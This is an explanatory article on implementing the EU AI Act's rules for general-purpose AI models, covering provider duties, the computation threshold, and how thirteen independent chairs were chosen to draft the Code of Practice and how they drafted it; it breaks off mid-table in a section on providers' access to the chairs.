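# Independent experts in implementing the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI rules

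## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and the role they give to outside experts

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers AI systems built for a particular use, such as screening job applicants or keeping a machine safe, and it also bans a few practices. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that make these models.

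The Commission has relied unusually heavily on people from outside government for the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI. Thirteen unpaid experts, most of them academics, wrote the Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. A separate panel of 60 experts, appointed by the Commission in June 2026, advises the regulator and can formally warn it about a model. Neither group can fine anyone or order a company to do anything. The experts matter because the law sets out its duties for these models in general terms, in a page or two, and somebody had to work out what those duties mean in practice.

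### Which models and companies the rules cover

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge.

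The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts offering a model through a download, a cloud service or a programming interface as placing it on the market. It also counts some purely internal use, if the model is essential to a service that the company sells to others. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

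"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the guidelines add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. There are exceptions, since a model can meet these criteria but lack significant generality, or have it without meeting them. A firm that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

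The Act places heavier duties on providers of a smaller group of models, those with what it calls systemic risk. It defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the leading models improve.

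To make this workable, lawmakers set a threshold in Article 51. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, unless its provider can show otherwise. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on the kind of number computers use to approximate decimals. A chip performing a thousand trillion of these operations per second would take more than 300 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days.

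The number measures how much calculation went into training the model, not what the model can do or what harm it might cause. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, treats training computation as an approximation of capability and states that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release. The number is practical because a developer knows it early, often before training has finished and the final model can be tested. Its weakness is that it stays fixed while the definition behind it changes. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but the official text of July 2026 still had the original figure.

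A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel.

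### What providers have to do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and it contains four main duties. The provider must

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give the companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
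- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the wishes of rightsholders who have opted out of having their works mined for data;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, and the exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

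Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

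Most of the difficulty is in Article 55, which doesn't specify which risks a company has to look for, how much testing is enough, or when a risk is low enough to release the model. The copyright duty in Article 53 is nearly as open-ended. Lawmakers left those questions to a code of practice and to whoever would write it.

### Why the detail went into a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended use, which works badly for a model with no single intended use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, general-purpose models went from a side issue to the most contested part of the law.

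The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, a database on European affairs. ChatGPT had appeared only days earlier, too late to have shaped the text much. The Council wanted to extend the rules for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had adopted a further measure specifying how. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, when public alarm about ChatGPT was well under way. It wanted the law itself to set concrete duties for what it called foundation models. It also suggested a regular dialogue between the AI Office and providers about good practice, but neither institution proposed codes of practice.

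The most likely source of the idea is a paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023, a few weeks before the negotiations ended. They objected to subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms" and instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", along with compulsory model cards (standardised fact sheets about a model). Under their proposal, European standards could come later.

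Parliament and Council reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that included codes of practice. There is no public record of how the codes came to be included, because the EU's institutions hold their final talks, known as trilogues, in private. The link to the three governments' paper is therefore an inference from timing and wording, but a fairly safe one, because neither side's earlier text contained anything comparable.

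The three governments had hoped for codes instead of statutory duties, but the Act has both. Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider they cover, and a code is only a way to show compliance with them. A company may refuse to sign, but it then has the extra work of demonstrating "alternative adequate means" of compliance to the Commission. The final law therefore partly resembles what the paper oddly called "mandatory self-regulation".

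Codes were also meant as a stopgap. Providers can rely on one until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that Europe's standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, whereas following a code does not give it that presumption. The Commission had not yet requested a standard when the Code appeared in July 2025, so for now the Code is the most detailed official account of what the law requires.

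### The Office, the Board, the Code and the panel

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, oversees and enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. The Commission alone is in charge of general-purpose models, while national authorities regulate many other kinds of AI.

The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises the Commission and took part in assessing whether the Code was adequate. The Act originally let the Commission go further and give a code "general validity" across the EU, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, removed that power.

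The Code, which the Commission presents in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and corresponds to Article 55. Signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright another way.

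The scientific panel, which came later, gives advice and does not write rules. It advises the AI Office and national authorities on matters such as how to evaluate a model, whether to class it as carrying systemic risk, and how to measure the computation used to train it. The European Commission appoints its members for renewable 24-month terms. They serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their employers.

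The panel has a different role from the Advisory Forum, although the Commission appointed both at the same time and announced them in one press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), which credits both with independent expertise. The Forum gathers interested parties from companies (including small ones and startups), civil society and academia. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do standards bodies. The Forum can take up almost any question about the Act, and an industry association could use it to give its view on the burden of the rules. The panel concentrates on general-purpose AI, and its members are chosen for their expertise, such as the ability to judge whether a company's safety tests were any good. Only the panel can issue a qualified alert.

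### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of general-purpose AI providers begin to apply |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission announces the members of the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |

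The European Commission promised that, from 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories of the code of practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. As a result, the rules that depend most on outside experts became enforceable more than a year before the high-risk rules, which took up most of the original proposal.

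### Two different legal footings

The Act treats its two groups of experts very differently. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice". Civil society, industry, academia and other stakeholders, "such as downstream providers and independent experts", "may support the process". The article gives independent experts no other role. In practice, professors drafted the Code and AI companies commented on it, the reverse of what a reader of the law in 2024 would have expected.

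Article 68 requires the Commission to provide for a scientific panel through an implementing act and to choose its members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise. Members must also meet conditions listed in the law. Recital 151 adds that they should be impartial and objective in their work and keep what they learn confidential.

None of this makes the chairs' work unlawful, because "support" is a loose word and Article 56 does not reserve the drafting for anyone. But lawmakers decided in advance only what kind of person should serve on the panel, not what kind should write the Code, so the AI Office had to set the terms for the thirteen people who wrote it.

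## How the thirteen chairs of the Code were chosen

In July 2024 it was far from certain that outside experts would write the Code. That month a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the AI Office objecting to a process that would initially have involved only the model providers. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they wanted civil society, academics and other companies to take part too. Within three weeks the AI Office published a plan that included all of these groups and gave the drafting to independent experts.

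The letter may have helped, but *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024) traces the arrangement to an earlier code, the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Many auditors thought the 2018 version of that code had let companies promise only the minimum. The Commission then pushed the participants into appointing an independent academic as chair, and the AI Office used this as its model. Kai Zenner was well placed to know, since he ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss and had worked on the AI Act negotiations. He and Cornelia Kutterer, a consultant and researcher, also credit Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, with suggesting codes for the AI Act. If they are right, the idea did not come only from the French, German and Italian paper.

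### An open call in August

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* came out on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and closed on 25 August. Companies, associations and experts all applied through the same online form. Academics and other independent experts could also use it to volunteer as chairs, and the AI Office set three criteria for them:

- expertise in the subject of at least one of the four working groups, which candidates could show through publications, academic posts, research projects or professional experience;
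- the ability to do the job, for example experience of moderating large discussions or of condensing comments from many parties, plus enough free time;
- independence, meaning no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality.

Candidates had to send a CV and a declaration of any direct or indirect interests related to the Code. The AI Office said it "might" publish both documents for those it appointed.

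Chairs did not have to live or work in the EU. The AI Office required civil society groups joining the discussions to have a presence there, and companies to have existing or planned operations, but it exempted academics and independent experts. A researcher at Stanford could therefore apply to write the Code.

The work was unpaid. The AI Office expected a weekly commitment and "intensive working periods" from September 2024 to April 2025, but the drafting went on until July. This limits who can volunteer. A professor or a think-tank researcher can often do such work on an employer's time, whereas a self-employed lawyer or an engineer at a small firm would lose income. The Commission's list gives an institution for all but one of the thirteen people appointed.

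The call also somewhat understated the chairs' power. It described their "main task" as synthesising other participants' submissions, moderating discussions and helping to deliver good drafting, and made clear only in a different passage that they would draft the Code themselves. The day after applications closed, Zenner and Kutterer called the future chairs the "de facto pen holders" and argued that the credibility of the process would depend on their independence.

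### Five weeks of waiting

Zenner and Kutterer expected the appointments by mid-September, but none had been made when three MEPs from different parties sent the Commission a written question about them. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, reported on 24 September that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process. This presumably referred to Breton's resignation as commissioner eight days earlier.

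The Commission announced the chairs on 30 September, the day of the opening meeting, which nearly 1,000 people attended online. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the full announcement, which contains a short biography of each chair and one sentence on how the AI Office chose them: the criteria "prioritised expertise, independence, and ensuring geographical diversity and gender balance".

The call under which candidates applied had not listed geography or gender among its criteria. Their use would have surprised few people in Brussels, since the EU weighs both in most appointments, and Zenner and Kutterer had predicted it. The chairs later gave a fuller list of criteria in the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025): expertise, experience, independence (including the absence of financial interests) and diversity of gender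 and geography.

The announcement left out how many people had volunteered as chairs, who had made the final choice, and why the AI Office preferred these thirteen to the others. The Commission did give figures for other parts of the process, such as the almost 430 submissions to its consultation. It came closest to giving a reason when it remarked that the two leaders of the first working group combined 25 years in copyright law with a doctorate from MIT and a record in AI research. Those may well be good reasons to appoint them, but the Commission didn't compare them with other candidates. Six months later, its public web page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still stated only that the AI Office had chosen the chairs "from interested independent experts".

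### Who they were

The table follows the Commission's announcement, including the country printed after each name. This is evidently the person's nationality, since several of the thirteen worked elsewhere.

| Working group | Name and rank | Country | Post in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair (transparency) | Spain | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
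| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair (copyright) | Germany | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt |
| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair (transparency) | United States | Society lead, Center for Research on Foundation Models, Stanford |
| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair (copyright) | France | Law professor, University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Austria | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna |
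| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Italy | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Germany | Independent systems designer |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Canada | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila |
| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Italy and Germany | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin |
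| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Canada | PhD candidate, University of Cambridge |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Netherlands | Fellow, Stanford Cyber Policy Center and Institute for Human-Centred AI |
| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Sweden | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security |
| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Germany | PhD candidate in computer science, Stanford |

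Eight of the thirteen chairs were men and five were women. Ten were citizens of EU countries, and four of those were German, counting Privitera, who also has Italian nationality. Of the other three, two were Canadian and one was American.

The group looks much less European by workplace. Eight of the thirteen had their listed post outside the EU, in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, including three at Stanford. Four worked in the EU, and the Commission gave no location for Zacherl. Six of the eight based outside the EU were vice-chairs. Three of the five people who led or co-led a working group were based in the EU, in Alicante, Frankfurt and Vienna.

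Nine of the thirteen chairs were at universities, including four professors and at least two doctoral students. Three worked for non-profit research or policy organisations, and Zacherl was self-employed. The Commission listed Anderljung's only current post as a fellowship at an American think tank, but Siméon Campos, who runs the risk-management organisation SaferAI, later introduced him as being from GovAI, a group based in Britain that studies AI governance. Either post would make him a non-profit researcher outside the EU. None of the thirteen worked for a model provider, although Zacherl had previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

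Seven of the thirteen chairs had a background in computer science or other technical work on AI, four in AI governance or technology policy, and two in law. This sorting takes some judgement, since Bommasani and Reuel, both among the seven, mainly study how AI affects society and how to govern it. The two lawyers, Peukert and Castets-Renard, were the two people in charge of copyright. The nine people who had to spell out the legal duties in Article 55 therefore had no lawyer among them, although the AI Office could advise them on the law.

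The nine safety chairs also came from a fairly small circle of people who had been advising several governments at once. Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and had been a researcher at Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded. Zacherl helped build the AI Safety Institute's technical teams, and Anderljung had been on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office. Privitera was lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review backed by 30 countries, and Oliver, from the transparency side, sat on its advisory panel. None of this was improper, and much of it is to be expected if few people know the subject.

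### The coordinating chair who never came

In its call, the AI Office also planned for one chair to "take on a central coordination role", keeping the work of the four groups consistent and merging their drafts. Zenner and Kutterer thought this person might be a ninth chair, in addition to two for each group. When the AI Office announced the thirteen people it had appointed, it did not name any of them as coordinator or explain what had happened to the role.

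The first draft appeared in November 2024, and Oliver, Peukert and colleagues signed it by working group, as "a group of independent Chairs and Vice-Chairs". No chair had the job of coordinating the three chapters, so the chairs and the AI Office had to do it together. The chapters ended up with separate authors and visibly different styles. A coordinator might not have prevented that, because copyright policy and tests for dangerous capabilities have little in common. The separation mattered later, when xAI signed only one chapter.

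### What members of Parliament asked

The three MEPs who had questioned the selection were Axel Voss of the centre-right European People's Party, Svenja Hahn of the liberal Renew group and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens. Kroet (2024) reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that they wanted to know how the Commission was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could deliver an adequate text in so little time. The Commission had not answered when it announced the names. Parltrack, a database of parliamentary records, lists a question from Hahn about the chairs' appointment, dated 5 December 2024 (*Written questions of Svenja HAHN*). By then the chairs had published their first draft and were two weeks from publishing the second, so an answer could hardly have changed who held the posts.

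It is less clear whether the MEPs objected to people from outside the EU. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* says their concerns were about the timing and the "international expertise" of the working group leaders, which could mean too much expertise or too little. Too little seems more likely. The MEPs wrote before the names were out, so they cannot have been reacting to the eight people with posts abroad, and a month earlier Voss's head of office had publicly urged the Commission to appoint "a significant number of internationally renowned experts". Zenner and Kutterer had also asked for strong EU representation because they thought the Code should focus on EU values. The AI Office met that request if representation is judged by the chairs' nationality, but not by where their employers are based.

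According to Bertuzzi (2024), in *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act's early days*, MEPs on a working group that monitors the Act met the AI Office in late October and asked for a list of the Code's participants. They also asked to give the chairs their views once the first draft was out.

### Was it a reasonable way to choose?

The best argument for the AI Office's choice is that it had few people to choose from. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given after the Code came out, Campos (2025) said that few people know about frontier AI (the most advanced models) and even fewer about managing its risks. He thought the reliance on experts was "pretty key" to what he considered a major success. Zenner and Kutterer had similarly argued beforehand that many leading AI safety experts were based outside the EU, so a Europeans-only list would exclude much of the field. They also argued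 that famous international names would make it easier for non-EU companies to accept the result. Most of the large American providers did sign, although they had other reasons too.

These sources are not neutral. SaferAI advises governments and companies on AI risk, and Campos regards the Code as an improved version of ideas that SaferAI had already published. Kutterer was an adviser to SaferAI when she wrote her article with Zenner. Their claim about scarcity is still plausible, because by 2024 people had been testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities for only a few years, and much of that work took place in American and British institutions.

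Campos described the nine safety chairs as "experts in AI risk management". That description is generous, because their official biographies show plenty of experience with AI and AI policy, but none mentions a career managing risk in an industry such as aviation, chemicals or nuclear power. Campos himself says the Code builds on methods from those industries. Many people in Europe know these methods well, so the scarcity argument doesn't explain why the AI Office appointed none of them. The argument is even weaker for copyright, since European universities have many specialists in that field.

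There is also a case for the younger vice-chairs. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, in Tech Policy Press, attributes much of the Code's adoption to their hands-on expertise and the "countless hours" they put in. That claim is hard to test from outside, but it fits the job, which was unpaid and intensive. More senior people might have been better known but had less time for the work.

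The deadline also favoured an open call, which was one of the few methods fast enough. The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, and two of those months had passed by the time the AI Office announced the chairs. The scientific panel, which had to go through a statutory procedure, had no members until June 2026. If the AI Office had waited for a body like that to write the Code, providers would have had binding duties for most of a year with no agreed account of what those duties meant.

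The main objection to the selection is its lack of accountability. No law set a procedure, so the AI Office wrote the criteria, applied them and announced the result without needing the consent of Parliament or the member states. A disappointed candidate or a sceptical MEP could do little more than compare the chairs' biographies with the criteria in the call. This mattered more than it would have for an ordinary advisory group, because the chairs were going to write the text by which the Commission would judge some of the world's largest companies.

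The shortage of experts and the deadline do not explain why the AI Office published no reasons for its choice of chairs. It had already collected a CV and a declaration of interests from every candidate, so it could have published the number of applicants and a paragraph on each appointment without delaying the first draft. It could then have cited this information when critics began asking whose interests the chairs served.

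## How the chairs turned consultation into a text

The thirteen chairs had seven months to turn a page or two of law into rules that a company could follow, and they took more than nine. The European AI Office had set out the method in its July call. It would hold a public consultation, and the chairs would write a draft based on the responses. Participants would then comment, the chairs would revise the draft, and after three such rounds there would be a Code.

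The AI Office opened the consultation on the same day as the call and closed it on 18 September 2024. The consultation asked about transparency and copyright, assessing and reducing systemic risk, and how to review the Code later, and it received 427 submissions. Twelve days after the deadline, the AI Office presented the first results at the opening meeting. According to *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the European Commission's notice of the event, the meeting was open only to eligible participants who had signed up in August.

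These participants made up the "Plenary", and each could join as many of the four working groups as they liked. The Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes how participants gave oral feedback, put questions to the chairs and answered the chairs' questions in live polls. With hundreds of people on a video call, few could speak, so most of the detailed comment came in writing. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

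### Three drafts and a final text

| Version | Published | Form | Main units | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | One document, 36 pages | 22 measures | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | One document, 66 pages | 21 commitments | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents | 18 commitments | 30 March 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three separately authored chapters | Commitments, by chapter | None |

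The chairs wrote the first version in about six weeks. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they admitted that it was "light in detail". Its three levels were measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators (KPIs) for checking whether a company has kept a promise, but most of the KPIs were missing. The chairs wanted agreement on the structure first and planned to write the details last to keep them up to date. They included open questions for participants on points they had not decided.

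Participants had two weeks to reply and sent 354 submissions. The chairs, who were unpaid and had other jobs, then had three weeks to produce the next draft, which meant handling about 17 submissions a day. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) opens with a warning that new material might later be removed, and that where a passage was unchanged, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". A participant whose suggestion was missing couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it or not yet considered it.

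The second draft was nearly twice as long as the first. It now put commitments at the top, with measures and sample KPIs under them. One sample KPI was the percentage of commitments for which a company's safety framework described procedures, with a target of 100%. A company could have reached that target by completing the paperwork, even if the procedures didn't work.

In this draft, the chairs also added a short box after several of the commitments to explain what they had changed and why. In the box on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they manage systemic risk, they wrote that some respondents had found the scope and structure unclear. They had therefore added clarifications and brought together requirements that had been scattered through the Code. Readers can see from this how some comments changed the text, but not who the respondents were or how many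 had complained.

In the next round, written comments were due on 15 January 2025, but the working group on governance met on 16 January and the copyright meeting was on 17 January. On the official schedule, participants had to comment on those parts before they could hear the chairs explain them. The chairs received 336 submissions. They had planned to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February but published it about three weeks late.

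The European Commission published the third draft as four documents, one containing the commitments and three containing the measures for carrying them out, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The chairs had removed the KPIs and sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and they told participants not to expect KPIs in the final Code. They also supplied an executive summary and a website for readers who did not want to read all four documents.

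The split suited the material because the sections differed in format and length. The transparency chairs had produced a form for companies to fill in, and the copyright chairs had written dense legal prose. The safety section ran to 61 pages, with diagrams and a glossary. By July the common document had also been dropped, leaving three separate chapters.

This raised the question of whether there was one code or three. Article 56 lets a provider whose models carry no systemic risk sign only the part on Article 53. It doesn't mention signing the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. The Commission accepted xAI's signature, so in practice companies can treat the chapters as separate codes, although the Commission still refers to a single Code. Nobody has much reason to challenge this in court, since companies that sign selectively benefit from it.

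### How much consultation there was

The AI Office's farewell message to participants lists more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and over 1,600 written responses. CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, reproduces the message in its post *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on the Code, adds 40 workshops and counts three rounds of consultation. There were four counting the one before the first draft.

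The third draft attracted roughly 480 responses if the total of 1,600 includes the opening consultation, and roughly 900 if it doesn't. Both figures are higher than those for the first and second drafts. Yet this was the only round not followed by another draft for comment. The Commission published nothing between the 30 March deadline and the final text 102 days later, so participants learned what the chairs had done with their comments only when it was too late to reply.

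The Code came out 69 days after the legal deadline of 2 May. Companies that had waited for the final text had 23 days to read it, decide whether to sign, and prepare before the duties it explains began to apply.

### What the chairs controlled and what the AI Office kept

The chairs decided what went into the text. They presented all three drafts in their own names, and the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists its nine writers on the front page. The chairs could adopt a rule that most participants disliked, and sometimes did. In its call, the AI Office had asked participants to look for "common ground" and mentioned reaching consensus, but the call provided for no vote and gave no group a veto. The final Code only had to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly.

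The AI Office controlled nearly all of the process around the drafting. It picked the chairs, wrote the consultation questions, managed the schedule and published the drafts. It originally planned for the working group on risk assessment to base its list of systemic risks on an AI Office proposal. It also advised the chairs on the law. In the second draft, the chairs listed "legal advice from the AI Office" among the main features of the process. The third draft had a similar list without that item, but nothing suggests that the advice stopped. It must have carried particular weight with the nine safety chairs, since none of them was a lawyer.

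The chairs and the AI Office disagreed in public at least once. In the second draft, the chairs listed five systemic risks that every signatory would have to consider: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. In an "information box" directly above the list, the AI Office argued that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code. It added that the list "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines".

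The chairs were doing what the Act provided for, since Article 56 expressly includes the type and nature of systemic risks among the subjects for a code. The AI Office still had a point, because a voluntary document is an odd place to define a term that binds everybody. A revised list stayed in the Code as an appendix. Signatories accept that they must read the safety chapter in line with any guidance the AI Office issues, which gives the Office a different kind of control.

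The chairs had less success in limiting who would have to follow their rules. They wrote the safety chapter for a handful of companies, and warned in the second draft that they might have to change it significantly if there turned out to be many more. The number depended on the computation threshold and the Commission's guidelines, and the chairs controlled neither. On the day the Code appeared, the nine safety chairs published a statement, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces in its web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that they had told the AI Office "clearly and repeatedly" that they were assuming 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to keep the group small, but a year later the threshold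 had not changed.

The AI Office also kept one subject for itself, the public summary of training data. Article 56 lists the level of detail in that summary as something a code should cover. The July call gave the subject to the first working group, but with a template from the AI Office as the minimum. By March 2025, the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the template as work done "in parallel and independently from the Code". According to the European Commission, participants could comment in writing once on the AI Office's preliminary ideas, by 31 January.

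This mattered because a company can decline to sign the Code but must fill in the template. Rightsholders were counting on the template to learn what had gone into the models. There is a reasonable case for leaving a binding form to a public authority instead of thirteen volunteers, but doing so meant the chairs had no say over the only document in this area that every provider had to complete.

### How other codes and standards come about

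The AI Office gave the drafting of the general-purpose AI code to the chairs, so providers did not control the text. This had no close precedent in EU digital regulation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, associations representing the companies that handle personal data write the codes of conduct and submit them to a data-protection authority. Codes under the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, also come from the platforms and other parties concerned. They may hire somebody to help with the drafting, but they keep control of the text.

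European technical standards are drafted differently, in working groups of experts, many of them from industry, at the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Like the chairs, each group's convenor prepares drafts, but the convenor has to bring the group to consensus, which gives a determined minority considerable power to delay. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on how the Act applies to AI systems that act on their own, says a code was chosen because formal standardisation was too slow for the Act's short timetable.

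The same article discusses the Code under the heading of self-regulation and describes it as shaped "to a significant extent" by industry. That may be a fair description of industry's influence, but the heading is misleading about who wrote the Code. Under real self-regulation the companies would have written it themselves, and here they could only comment on it.

The companies had strong leverage because they could refuse to sign. A demanding code without signatures would have been a failure for the chairs and an embarrassment for the Commission. The Commission also had leverage, since the Act allowed it to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready in time. The chairs therefore needed a code that the main providers would sign and the Commission would accept, but they did not need consensus on each sentence.

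### Who answers for the result

Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the work on copyright, has since argued that this arrangement diffused responsibility. The chairs drafted the text, the providers signed it, and the Commission and the member states approved it. Nobody controlled all three steps, and there was never a formal vote. Peukert saw the process from the inside, but as a co-author he is not a neutral judge of how much responsibility the chairs bear for the text.

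The claim seems too strong when applied to the Code's legal effect. The chairs could write what they liked, but the text had no legal effect until the AI Office and the AI Board had assessed it as adequate and published their reasons. If the Code falls short of the Act, those two bodies are responsible for accepting it.

Peukert's argument about the content is stronger. If a safeguard is weaker in the final text than in the third draft, readers can't tell from the chairs' closing statement whether the chairs changed their minds, a company persuaded them, or the AI Office advised that the safeguard went beyond the Act. The statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but gives no examples. The chairs can't easily add any now, because all thirteen had to sign a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI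 Office's written approval. The AI Office can therefore decide how much the chairs may reveal about its own influence.

The Commission's public statements added to the uncertainty about who was responsible for the code. It announced each draft as "written by independent experts" and also as reflecting the views of stakeholders, while describing the AI Office's role as "pivotal". In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), it said it had "received" the final version. Each description is accurate but incomplete, and together they allow everyone involved to hold someone else responsible for the text.

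The AI Office could have avoided some of this by building on the explanatory boxes in the second draft and requiring a similar note for every important change, stating whether the change came from the chairs, the participants or legal advice. The notes would have taken time that the chairs did not have, but they would not have required a different division of labour.

### The same design, used again

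In November 2025 the Commission began work on a second code, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated content under Article 50 of the Act. Independent experts again wrote the drafts. They finished a second draft by 5 March 2026, incorporating written comments from hundreds of participants, as the Commission reported in *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

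The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as a voluntary guide to duties that would apply from 2 August, such as labelling deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The experts took about seven months, and companies had 53 days to prepare, compared with 23 for the general-purpose AI code. The subject was much narrower, though, and this time the AI Office had a working procedure from the start.

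## Who had access to the chairs

Everyone who took part in drafting the general-purpose AI code could send the chairs written comments. Model providers also met the chairs in workshops closed to the other participants, most of whom saw the chairs only on crowded video calls. In April 2025 two campaign groups argued that this had given large technology companies an unfair advantage, which the Commission denied.

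| Channel | Model providers | Civil society, rightsholders, academics and other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Yes | Yes |
| Written comments on the three drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Working-group meetings and plenaries, where few could speak | Yes | Yes |
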